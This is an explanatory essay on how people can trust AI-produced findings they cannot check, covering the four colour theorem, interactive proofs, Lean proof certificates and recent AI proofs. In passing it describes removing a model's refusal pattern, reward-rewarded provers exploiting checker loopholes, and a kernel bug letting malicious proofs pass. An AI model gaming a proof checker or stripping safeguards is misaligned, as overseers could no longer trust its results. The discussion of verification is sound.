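# Communicating AI findings that humans cannot verify

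## What makes a finding too hard for people to check

Communicating AI findings that humans cannot verify means conveying a conclusion, with some grounds for believing it, to people who cannot follow the work behind it. The problem is older than AI. Patients act on diagnoses they could not have made, and mathematicians cite theorems whose proofs they have never read. In those cases someone else has usually followed the reasoning, but AI systems now produce results that may rest on reasoning no one has followed.

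Most of these systems are large language models, neural networks whose basic training task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text (Park, *Automation Without Understanding*, 2026). Developers then train them further and let them work on a problem at length before they answer. By late 2026 the strongest of them do research mathematics. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points in the plane that Paul Erdős had posed eighty years earlier. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that a later model found solutions to ten research problems with about $2,000 worth of computing. Axios reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) that in September a stronger internal model proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion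 of fluids, can develop a singularity in finite time. IBTimes Australia reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* that in October OpenAI published a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Institutions are also beginning to delegate judgement to such models in areas where nothing like a proof exists.

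### The four colour theorem

The four colour theorem, which two mathematicians proved with a computer in 1976, shows the parts that any such result has. In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours were enough to colour a map of the counties of England. Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* states the general result that four colours suffice for any planar map of connected countries, if countries that share a segment of border, rather than just a point, must differ in colour. This statement, which a child can understand, is the *finding*, meaning the conclusion as distinct from the work that led to it.

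The *derivation* is the full chain of steps, data or computation that supports the finding. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by contradiction. They assumed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it would have to contain at least one of 1,936 small arrangements of neighbouring countries. With a computer, they went through the arrangements and showed that each would allow the map to be reduced to a smaller one that also needs five colours, which is impossible if the first map was the smallest. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, put the work at thousands of hours of machine time.

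A *summary* is a shorter text that states part of the content of a derivation or body of material. The argument about the smallest map is an accurate summary that takes a minute to read, but a reader who has only the summary cannot tell whether the 1,207th arrangement shrinks as it should.

A *certificate* is an object or procedure that lets a weak checker confirm a finding without following its derivation. For example, a coloured copy of a map can show that four colours are enough for that map, because anyone can check that no two neighbours share a colour. No picture can show this for all maps at once, which is what the four colour theorem claims. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the whole proof in Coq, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every logical step of a proof written as code. Lean, which most of the recent AI results use, is another proof assistant.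 Someone who trusts the software and has read the theorem's statement carefully can accept the theorem without checking any of the proof's cases themselves.

An *explanation* is an account that lets readers use a finding, extend it and predict from it, rather than only repeat it. The weaker theorem that five colours suffice has such an explanation. Its proof fits on a page, and a student who has learned it can point to the step that needs the fifth colour and say why the argument fails with four. Nobody has a comparable account of why four are enough. Thomas and three colleagues later reduced the number of arrangements to 633, still using a computer, and two decades after Appel and Haken he wrote that the result was "not yet fully understood".

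### Checking without understanding

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that Appel and Haken's 1976 argument for the four-color theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. He argued that a proof must be convincing, able to persuade a rational person of its conclusion; surveyable, so that mathematicians can go through it and verify it; and formalizable, so that its conclusion follows only from logical relations between concepts. He thought the 1976 argument was not surveyable, and described it as a traditional proof with a gap filled by a well-designed experiment, the computer run. In his view, anyone who accepted the theorem was therefore changing the meaning of "proof".

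An earlier attempt at the same problem suggests that the three criteria are only loosely connected. The barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem in 1879, and according to Quanta Magazine (2023) mathematicians accepted it for over a decade before the flaw was found. Kempe's argument was convincing and surveyable, but it was wrong, so no one could have formalized it. Gonthier's work showed that the 1976 argument can be fully formalized, yet no person can survey it. Tymoczko's objection has therefore lost much of its force as a point about certainty, because people can read every line of a proof and miss the error.

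Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. Teachers do not reject a proof because their students cannot follow it, so mathematicians should not reject one because they find it hard. Splitting a problem into cases is also a respectable method, and 1,936 cases are only an extreme use of it. This argument seems right for proofs that are hard to survey, but it is less convincing for a proof that would take more than a human lifetime to read.

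People also expect a proof to explain why the theorem is true, and this part of the objection has lasted. A derivation that nobody can survey may establish that a statement is true, as an observation does, without showing why. More than thirty years after Appel and Haken's announcement, the computer scientist Lipton (2009) was still asking in *the four color theorem* whether any proof existed that a human could check.

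In contrast, nine mathematicians verified the model's argument for the Erdős result of 2026 and rewrote it in ordinary mathematical language, in a companion paper published on the day of the announcement. They reported that human experts had to discuss, simplify and improve the argument before the field could absorb it. Park distinguishes a proof, which is a product, from understanding, which is a capacity. Here the derivation was short enough, and its ideas familiar enough, for experts to get from the proof to an understanding of it. Many findings have longer derivations, less familiar ideas, or both.

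### Five obstacles to checking

At least five things can prevent people from checking a finding, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

The most obvious reason is length. One example is the problem of giving each whole number from 1 to *n* one of five colours so that *a*, *b* and *c* are never all the same colour when *a* + *b* = *c*. This is possible for *n* = 160, and the proof is a list of 160 colours that a patient reader could check in an afternoon. It is impossible for *n* = 161, but the computer-generated proof must rule out all 5¹⁶¹ candidate colourings, a number with 113 digits, and takes up two petabytes. Yu and Jia note that even the compressed version, about 70 gigabytes, is far too long for a person to check.

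Long chains of reasoning raise the same difficulty as long lists of cases. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, fills a few hundred printed pages. The version written for a proof assistant has about half a million lines of code and hundreds of millions of elementary steps. Yu and Jia use a generous estimate of a thousand steps an hour for a human reader, so a hundred million steps would take fifty years of full-time work. Reading a random sample does not help much, because a single bad step invalidates a proof and any feasible sample would probably miss it.

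Findings can also be too numerous for people to check, whatever the length of each one. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results, in a release announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model had tried about 4,000 problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's commercial product. Leech and colleagues very roughly price that much thinking at $100 to $1,000, but the price of an expert's time to read a research paper has not fallen to match.

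The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected statements. Accounts differ on who caught the error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says the company found the problems in an internal audit.

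About 42% of the main results came with a complete proof in Lean. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. The rest needed human readers, who were scarce. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard went through thirty manuscripts in his own area and found seven relevant and one formally verified. Another number theorist, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

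In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz drew a more favourable conclusion. He argued that the model's own checking must be good, because plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake and many more errors would otherwise have surfaced by now. This argument has some weight for famous problems, which attract hostile readers. But when only two or three specialists in the world care about a result, the lack of reported errors may only mean that none of them has checked it yet. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the independent mathematicians whom OpenAI consulted on the release were more cautious, calling publication the start of a process in which people still have to understand the work.

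A third obstacle is that a finding might rest on concepts that nobody has, which would be a problem even with one short result and unlimited time to check it. This possibility comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. Researchers examine activations, the numbers that a network computes internally while it processes an input, and have matched many patterns in them to familiar ideas. They found one for refusal, and a model refused far fewer requests once they had removed it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) is about patterns that match no human idea. An experimenter could locate such a pattern, switch it on and off, and record every change in the model's behaviour, but still be unable to say what it stands for. If a model's diagnosis or forecast depended on that pattern, nobody could put the model's reasons into words.

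People can learn an unfamiliar concept, but a finding might depend on one that they have no way to describe. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and an English speaker can learn the distinction in a minute. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture used class field towers, a tool from a distant branch of number theory that few had thought to apply to points in a plane, but the tool already existed and experts could follow its use. Pierucci and colleagues offer a counting argument that some properties cannot be described. There are infinitely many finite descriptions, but the possible properties of an idealized network's internal states form a larger infinity, so some properties must lack a description. The argument is sound, but it does not show that any trained model uses such a property, which they treat as an open empirical question. This obstacle has the least evidence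 behind it of the five.

People can understand some findings but cannot check them, because no test is available. Park expects models to give advice on military logistics, among other areas. Suppose a model recommends one supply route over another and the convoy arrives safely. Nobody will ever observe what would have happened on the other route, and a single safe arrival is weak evidence about the quality of the advice. Before the decision, officials have even less evidence. Park wants them to be able to ask what the system optimized and which evidence it left out, and proposes requiring systems to put the claims on which a decision depends into a form that a machine can check. Park concedes that a valid proof can still start from false premises or answer a badly specified question.

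The last obstacle arises when the evidence lies only inside the model. A few years ago, researchers trained a small network on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 + 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour dial. They could easily check its answers, but they had to examine its internal computations to find out how it produced them. The network had turned each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers became a rotation by one angle and then the other, and it combined the angles through trigonometric identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. No one had taught it this method, and its answers alone could not have revealed it, because a network that had memorized the whole addition table would have given the same ones.

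The decoding worked in this case because the concepts were old, so the researchers could recognize Fourier analysis, the mathematics of waves and rotations, in the network's numbers. A language model can also describe its own method in fluent English, but the description might not match the computation, and the evidence that could settle whether it does is again in the activations. The leading models are many orders of magnitude larger than that small network.

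## Certificates that confirm a result without anyone following it

Certificates remove the obstacle of length more completely than they remove the other four. The simplest certificates are answers that are hard to find but easy to test. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a number with 21 digits, equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He said that finding the two factors took him three years of Sundays, but anyone can multiply them and check the result in an hour or so. The multiplication proves the factorization is correct even if Cole was dishonest or could not have explained his method.

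Randomness lets some tests use even less computation. Suppose a computer multiplies two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and reports the product *C*. Recomputing *C* by the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of 10,000 numbers, *x*, and compare *Cx* with *A*(*Bx*), which takes about 300 million. The two always agree if *C* is right, and they will almost always differ if even one of its hundred million entries is wrong.

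Both tests need an object that one party can give the other. A claim that something does not exist has no obvious object of this kind, which is why the proof for the five-colour problem on the numbers up to 161 took up two petabytes. In the 1980s computer scientists began to study whether a conversation could replace such a document.

### Questioning an untrusted prover

In an interactive proof, a strong prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier tests it with questions the prover cannot predict. Thaler's *A Crash Course on Fast Interactive Proofs* gives two requirements. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier (completeness), and the verifier must catch a lying prover with high probability, even one with unlimited computing power (soundness). The verifier therefore doesn't have to assume anything about the prover's motives or abilities, which makes interactive proofs attractive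 for AI systems when these are in doubt.

The central example is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990. It concerns a polynomial in several variables and the total of its values when each variable is 0 or 1. Take

*g*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = 2*x*₁³ + *x*₁*x*₃ + *x*₂*x*₃.

There are eight ways to set three variables to 0 or 1, and the prover claims that the eight values of *g* add up to 12. Both parties calculate in a finite field, which here means they keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime, say 101. This gives the verifier a finite set of numbers to draw random challenges from. All the numbers below are smaller than 101, so the arithmetic looks ordinary.

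In the first round the prover leaves *x*₁ open and adds up *g* over the four settings of *x*₂ and *x*₃. The four terms are 2*x*₁³, 2*x*₁³ + *x*₁, 2*x*₁³ and 2*x*₁³ + *x*₁ + 1, so the prover sends

*s*₁(*x*₁) = 8*x*₁³ + 2*x*₁ + 1.

The verifier computes *s*₁(0) + *s*₁(1) = 1 + 11 = 12, which matches the claim. So far this proves little, since a dishonest prover could invent a polynomial with the right total. The verifier therefore draws a random number, 2, and computes *s*₁(2) = 64 + 4 + 1 = 69. If the prover's polynomial is the true one, the four values of *g*(2, *x*₂, *x*₃) must add up to 69. The prover must now prove this claim, which has one fewer variable.

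In the second round the prover leaves *x*₂ open and sends *s*₂(*x*₂) = 34 + *x*₂. The verifier checks that 34 + 35 = 69, draws the challenge 3 and computes *s*₂(3) = 37. In the third round the prover sends *s*₃(*x*₃) = 16 + 5*x*₃. The verifier checks that 16 + 21 = 37, draws the challenge 6 and computes *s*₃(6) = 46. The remaining claim, that *g*(2, 3, 6) = 46, no longer involves a sum, so the verifier can check it alone. It computes 2·2³ + 2·6 + 3·6 = 16 + 12 + 18 = 46 and accepts because the values match.

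Now suppose the prover had claimed 13. The true *s*₁ adds up to 12, so the prover must send a different polynomial, such as 8*x*₁³ + 3*x*₁ + 1, which gives 1 + 12 = 13. At the challenge 2 this equals 71 instead of the true 69, and the prover must now defend 71. It can send 34 + 3*x*₂, which gives 34 + 37 = 71, but at the challenge 3 this equals 43 instead of the true 37. A third false polynomial, 16 + 11*x*₃, gives 16 + 27 = 43 and equals 82 at the challenge 6. Each false polynomial passed the check in its own round but left the prover with another false claim to defend, and the verifier rejects the last one after computing *g*(2, 3, 6) = 46.

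A lying prover succeeds only if a false polynomial happens to agree with the true one at the number the verifier draws. In the example, the two first-round polynomials agree at 0, so if the first challenge had been 0, the prover could have answered truthfully from then on and the verifier would have accepted the false total of 13. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, and the verifier rejects any polynomial whose degree is higher than *g* allows. The degrees here are 3, 1 and 1, so the chance that the verifier accepts a false total is at most 5 divided by the size of the field. With 101 elements, that is about 5%. Practical systems use fields with 2¹²⁸ elements or more, so the chance is at most about 1.5 in 10³⁸.

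The verifier ends up almost certain that the total is 12 without having evaluated *g* at any of the eight points in the sum. The first message also revealed that the terms with *x*₁ = 0 contribute 1 and the others 11. A zero-knowledge proof would reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim. As ZKProof's *Sum-check protocol* (2020) points out, the protocol is not zero-knowledge, though cryptographers can combine it with other tools to make it so. The verifier has learned nothing about why the total is 12, and cannot convince someone else by showing them the transcript, because a prover who knew the challenges in advance could have produced a similar transcript for a false total.

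With only eight terms, adding them up directly would have been less work for the verifier. With 100 variables, the sum has more than 10³⁰ terms, but the verifier still reads only 100 short polynomials and evaluates *g* once. In the standard protocol, the prover still does at least as much work as computing the sum.

Many other questions can be rewritten as sums of this kind. A logical formula combines yes/no variables with *and*, *or* and *not*. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then *y* and *z* becomes *yz*, *y* or *z* becomes *y* + *z* − *yz*, and not *y* becomes 1 − *y*. The resulting polynomial equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so summing it over all settings of the variables counts the solutions. In a large enough field, a prover who shows that the count is 0 has shown that no solution exists. This would even cover the five-colour problem for 161. However,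 coding each number's colour takes three yes/no variables, or 483 in all, and a prover who simply added up the terms would face more than 10¹⁴⁵ of them, a far larger task than producing the two-petabyte proof.

Adi Shamir extended the counting protocol to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a verifier with limited time can check a prover's answer through a conversation. PSPACE is the class that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. Both limits grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One PSPACE problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. The full tree of possible games is enormous, but a strong enough player could convince a much weaker one of the answer.

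The theorem also limits what a verifier can come to accept in this way. A machine with limited memory and unlimited time can run through every possible conversation and work out how often the best possible prover would succeed. Such a machine could therefore decide by itself anything that one prover could convince one verifier of, whatever protocol they used.

### What Lean checks

Few AI results have come with an interactive proof. In mathematics, the usual certificate is a complete proof in Lean, and the weak checker is a small program that only applies fixed rules. In Lean, a statement is a *type*, a kind of specification, and a proof is an object that meets it. For example, a proof that *P* implies *Q* is a function that turns any proof of *P* into a proof of *Q*. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of lecture notes from an MIT course, describes a design in which a small trusted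 kernel checks untrusted proof objects.

Most of Lean's code lies outside the kernel. This code fills in omitted details, searches for routine steps and translates what people write into the kernel's much plainer language. A fault in it usually does no harm, because the kernel rejects the resulting faulty proof. The same is true of a mistake by the proof's author, human or machine. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration in algebra, notes that such proofs are only as trustworthy as the kernel's code.

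A proof also rests on axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics, uses three. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) lists them as propositional extensionality, classical choice and quotient soundness. Propositional extensionality lets users treat two statements as equal when each implies the other. Classical choice lets them pick an element from any collection known to be nonempty. Quotient soundness guarantees that when objects are sorted into classes, related objects fall into the same class. Most mathematicians readily accept all three.

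Lean will still compile a file if its authors add axioms to the usual three or write `sorry` in place of a step they have not proved. A Lean command prints every axiom on which a theorem depends, and its output is worth reading. In *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), the main theorem contains no `sorry` but depends on four additional axioms. Two are results from the literature. The other two let the proof rely on 25 programs that run outside the kernel, so a reader must also trust Lean's compiler. The paper discloses all this, but someone who heard only that "Lean checked it" would assume more than the kernel had confirmed.

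Kernels have bugs too, and one remedy is to write a second kernel. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a checker written in Lean itself that can verify all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the original. Another checker, nanoda, is written in the programming language Rust. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a bug, fixed in July, that would have let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of anything. Nanoda did not have this bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Two checkers therefore protect well against accidental errors but less well against an author who studies both.

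How strictly a proof should be checked depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from possibly malicious ones that try to mislead, and it recommends stricter checks for the latter. Proofs from an AI system that was rewarded for every accepted proof are hard to place in either group. The system may exploit a loophole without intending to deceive anyone, if doing so has earned it rewards before. Stricter checks seem the sensible default for such a system.

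The strictest routine check uses a tool named Comparator. A person first writes a short reference file containing the statement to be proved and an empty proof. According to Lean's documentation, a successful check guarantees that the submitted proof proves the statement in the reference file, uses only permitted axioms and passes Lean's kernel. This guarantee depends on some assumptions, for example that the sandbox in which the proof runs is secure. If the user also turns on nanoda, a second kernel, only one of the two kernels has to be correct.

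The number theory paper *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) includes a test of Comparator. The tool rejected the proof when the reference file had 5812 in place of 5811 in a small constant. Comparator can detect that two statements differ in the fourth digit, but it cannot determine which one was intended.

### A true theorem about the wrong object

People have to compare the formal statement with the intended claim themselves. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, gives a toy example of how this goes wrong. Suppose a library defines `IsPrime` to mean "prime and greater than 3". It can then contain a valid proof that every `IsPrime` number leaves remainder 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A kernel would accept this proof, but a reader who takes the name at face value will think the result holds for all primes, which is false for 2 and 3.

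The paper's real case is much harder to inspect. Moonshine began with a coincidence between two distant parts of mathematics. The number 196,884 appears in the expansion of the *j*-function, which classifies certain curves, and it is one more than 196,883, the dimension of the smallest space on which a huge symmetry group, the Monster, acts non-trivially. Mathematicians explained the coincidence with an infinite-dimensional structure, *V*♮, whose symmetries form the Monster and whose dimensions appear in the expansion of the *j*-function. Guu's formal theorem states just that in three lines of Lean.

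Those lines contain names such as `Vnat`, `jInvariant` and `MonsterGroup`, and the theorem means what a mathematician expects only if each name does. Different teams wrote the two large libraries that define these names. One is the AI company Axiom's formalization of the classification of finite simple groups. The libraries used different versions of Lean and represented a key object in different coordinates, so Guu had to build a bridge between them and prove it correct. A reader who checks all of this has checked only one version, and a later update can change a definition while everything still compiles. Guu warns of "semantic debt", which builds up when people reuse definitions whose meaning nobody has examined.

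The name of the theorem can mislead as well. The conjecture for which Richard Borcherds won a Fields Medal concerns a separate series for every element of the Monster. *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (Popov and Rastelli, 2026) proves a version of that stronger result. It shows that each series has the right general character, but it does not match each one to the particular group that the original conjecture assigns to it. Both papers are clear about what they prove, but the headline "moonshine formalized" could refer to either theorem.

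Popov and Rastelli, whose library was one of Guu's two sources, regard "a true theorem about the wrong object" as the main risk of such work. They guard against it with a 2,807-page companion book that prints each formal statement beside its textbook version and explains every convention. After an outside reviewer's report, they also searched for vacuous theorems, those with conditions that nothing can satisfy. For example, "every even prime above 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no even primes above 2. They flagged 97 declarations, none of them a headline result. The search was worthwhile, but few readers will check a book that long, so it mostly gives them something else to take on trust.

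The gap is limited, though, because only the definitions in the final statement, and the definitions they depend on, affect what it means. If a lemma deep inside the proof uses an odd definition, the kernel still confirms that the conclusion follows. Semantic debt is therefore a much bigger problem for people who want to reuse a library than for people who want to know whether one theorem is true. The MIP* = RE formalization takes advantage of this by putting its theorem and all the definitions behind it in a single file, which an outsider can audit without reading the rest of the library. Moonshine is harder to audit because its statement mentions `Vnat`, which takes a large theory to define.

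### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Its statement is about as easy to inspect as a statement can be. Guu contrasts it with moonshine because the theorem's statement involves only whole numbers, addition, powers and equality.

In August 2026 a team at the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only one line, the statement of the goal. Dozens of copies of Claude, working in parallel, wrote the rest, which came to 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. Before working on a statement, the agents usually had other agents check that it was true, and these reviews caught several false ones. On the last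 morning, one reviewing agent approved a false lemma because it had argued through a case instead of computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to write a proof. The reviews saved time, but the soundness of the result did not depend on them, because Lean's kernel checks every proof and should never accept one of a false lemma.

The agents worked on a platform called Prove2Me, which checked each theorem separately, assuming that the theorems it relied on were true. When the last theorem passed, a Claude agent told the team that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team then recompiled everything from source as a single project. The build would have failed if the final theorem had used a `sorry` or any axiom beyond the usual three. Comparator confirmed that the statement matched the one in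 the reference file, and nanoda accepted every declaration. The project also derives Mathlib's own version of the theorem from Claude's, so a reader does not have to trust any definition that Claude introduced.

This certificate came three decades after the explanation. According to Anthropic's announcement, Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap about two months into the checking, and Wiles needed a year and Richard Taylor's help to close it. The 1995 paper was 129 pages long. Claude followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor's later, simpler account of the same argument. Hardly any experts doubted the theorem by 2026, so the formalization added little to confidence in its truth, but it showed that machines can now produce certificates at this scale. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalize the theorem, said that such techniques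 would help to check mathematics generated by language models, which typically takes people a great deal of effort.

Nobody would learn the proof from Claude's code, which Claude itself assessed as not readable as mathematics. Anthropic published it without comments. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Results with famous names, such as "Ribet" and "Mazur", are restricted versions that cover only what the argument needs, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. This is the `IsPrime` problem again. It does not affect the proof of Fermat's theorem, but it could mislead anyone who reuses these results elsewhere.

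In newer work, the certificate often comes before a readable proof. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post by Fortnow, a co-inventor of sum-check, on the blog Computational Complexity, describes Lean as a kind of time-stamp that researchers use to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow. OpenAI formalized its Navier–Stokes result in full. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems, held back one result because its Lean verification had not finished.

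### Learning from a stranger

A prover and a verifier normally agree on what their messages mean, whether they exchange polynomials or Lean code. That agreement could fail if a powerful system used concepts that no person has. *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (Juba and Sudan, 2007) works out what follows when there is no such agreement at all. It opens with a story in which Alice, an extraterrestrial, sends radio messages to Bob on Earth, and the two have no language in common. Bob has limited computing power and wants the answer to a hard yes/no question. Alice is helpful in a minimal sense, meaning that she would lead some possible Bob, who knew how to talk to her, to the right answer regardless of what the two had said before.

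They proved that Bob can get the answer to any question in PSPACE. He tries every possible program for translating between Alice's signals and his own language, starting with the shortest. With each one, he treats the translated Alice as the prover in an interactive proof, first for "yes" and then for "no". If neither proof succeeds, he moves on to the next translator. A bad translation only turns Alice into a bad prover, which the protocol's soundness guards against. Eventually he reaches a translator that works.

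Neither this method nor any other works beyond PSPACE, because for any strategy Bob might adopt, there is an Alice who would help somebody else but misleads him. If Bob fully trusted an all-powerful Alice and shared a language with her, she could tell him the answer to any question. If he understands her but does not trust her, he can gain only what interactive proofs can verify, which is PSPACE. The limit is the same if he is willing to trust her but does not understand her.

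Bob can succeed in this sense without understanding Alice. The paper describes a case in which Alice means "right" when Bob hears "left", with every related word swapped to match. The conversation would make sense to both of them, and Bob might never notice the swap. He gets correct answers to his questions but may misunderstand everything else Alice said.

The method is also impractically slow. If the shortest working translator is 100 bits long, Bob may have to try about 10³⁰ others first, and Juba and Sudan show that, under a standard assumption, some slowdown of this kind is unavoidable. In *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, Juba and Sudan (2010) call this inefficiency a principal criticism of the theory. They reply that communication becomes fast when the two parties have even slightly compatible expectations about which protocols are natural. Language models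 presumably meet that condition most of the time, because they learn from human text. If so, finding a translator is a minor problem, but the limit on what an untrusted party can establish remains.

The idea extends beyond yes/no questions. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2009) considers a computer that wants to print but does not know the printer's format. It can try every format and check the paper each time. To succeed, it needs "sensing", the ability to tell whether it is making progress towards its goal. With sensing, a user (here, the computer) can succeed with any server (here, the printer) that would help some other user, after a finite number of mistakes. Sensing is easy with a printer but much harder with advice on supply routes. Mistakes in routing a convoy can also do more harm than misprints, and the theory puts no useful limit on the harm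 a mistake may do before the user notices it.

### Two limits

Certificates need a claim that someone has stated exactly. A kernel cannot check "This route is safer" until someone decides what counts as safe, over what period and according to which data. Two competent officials could settle those points differently, and a certificate that is correct under one official's definition could be irrelevant to the other. In mathematics, a reader who suspects an error in `IsPrime` can at least look up the usual definition in a textbook.

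A certificate also doesn't show why the claim is true. The verifier who accepted a total of 12 cannot tell from the exchange how the total would change if *g* had one more term, and would have to question the prover again. Anyone who wants to know why Fermat's Last Theorem is true can read Darmon, Diamond and Taylor and ignore the 13 million lines. But when a model finds a new proof and writes it in Lean first, the code may be the only account of the argument.

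## The Riemann hypothesis proof, from 17 million lines of code to readable accounts

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. It consisted of a four-page note and about 17.4 million lines of Lean, with no paper. Within ten days other people had checked the code, shortened it to less than a hundredth of its length and begun to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language.

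### What the hypothesis claims

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns how much the number of primes below a given limit can differ from the estimate given by a standard formula, the logarithmic integral. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, making up 25% of the numbers up to 100 but only about 7.8% of those up to a million, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. In an example from Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026), the formula gives about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion numbers and is off by only 38,262.

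A pattern that holds in every case people have counted can still fail for larger numbers. The formula has given slightly too many primes in every count so far, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it eventually gives too few. The first such case is probably near 10³¹⁶.

Riemann studied the primes through the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1 it is the sum ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Each point where the function equals zero, called a zero, adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the height of the wave at *x* grows roughly like *x* raised to the zero's real part. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on have almost no effect. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the others have real part ½.

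If so, the error grows only a little faster than the square root of *x*. Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that, if the hypothesis is true, the error is less than √*x* · ln *x* / (8π) for every *x* from 2,657 upwards. At a trillion, the bound is about 1.1 million, and the actual error is far smaller. At 10⁴⁰, where nobody has counted the primes, the bound guarantees that the estimate is accurate to about 17 digits. Until November 2026, anyone who used this bound had to add "if the Riemann hypothesis is true".

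### The note and the code

Alpöge's code came as 175,187 files in 14 compressed archives. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, that is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Alpöge presented only the code because, he said, a prose version would have been an "unreadable travesty". In a footnote that many news reports repeated, he put the length of such a version at more than 250,000 pages. According to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, he said on 23 November that this number was a joke, and that the Lean proof contained a lot of obvious garbage but did compile.

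Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the note's outline of the method. The method descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement about function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To bound the number of solutions of an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution, just as (*x* − 3)⁵ is zero five times over at 3. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at each solution, there are at most ten solutions. Stepanov's method uses derivatives to confirm that a zero is repeated, but whole numbers have no derivatives.

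Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift takes the place of one repetition. Claude suggested using about √*X* lifts for a sum over the primes up to *X*, or about a million lifts for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge expected this one-line suggestion to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". His timeline of the work runs from 6 October to 16 November. He wrote that he had chosen the direction, but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

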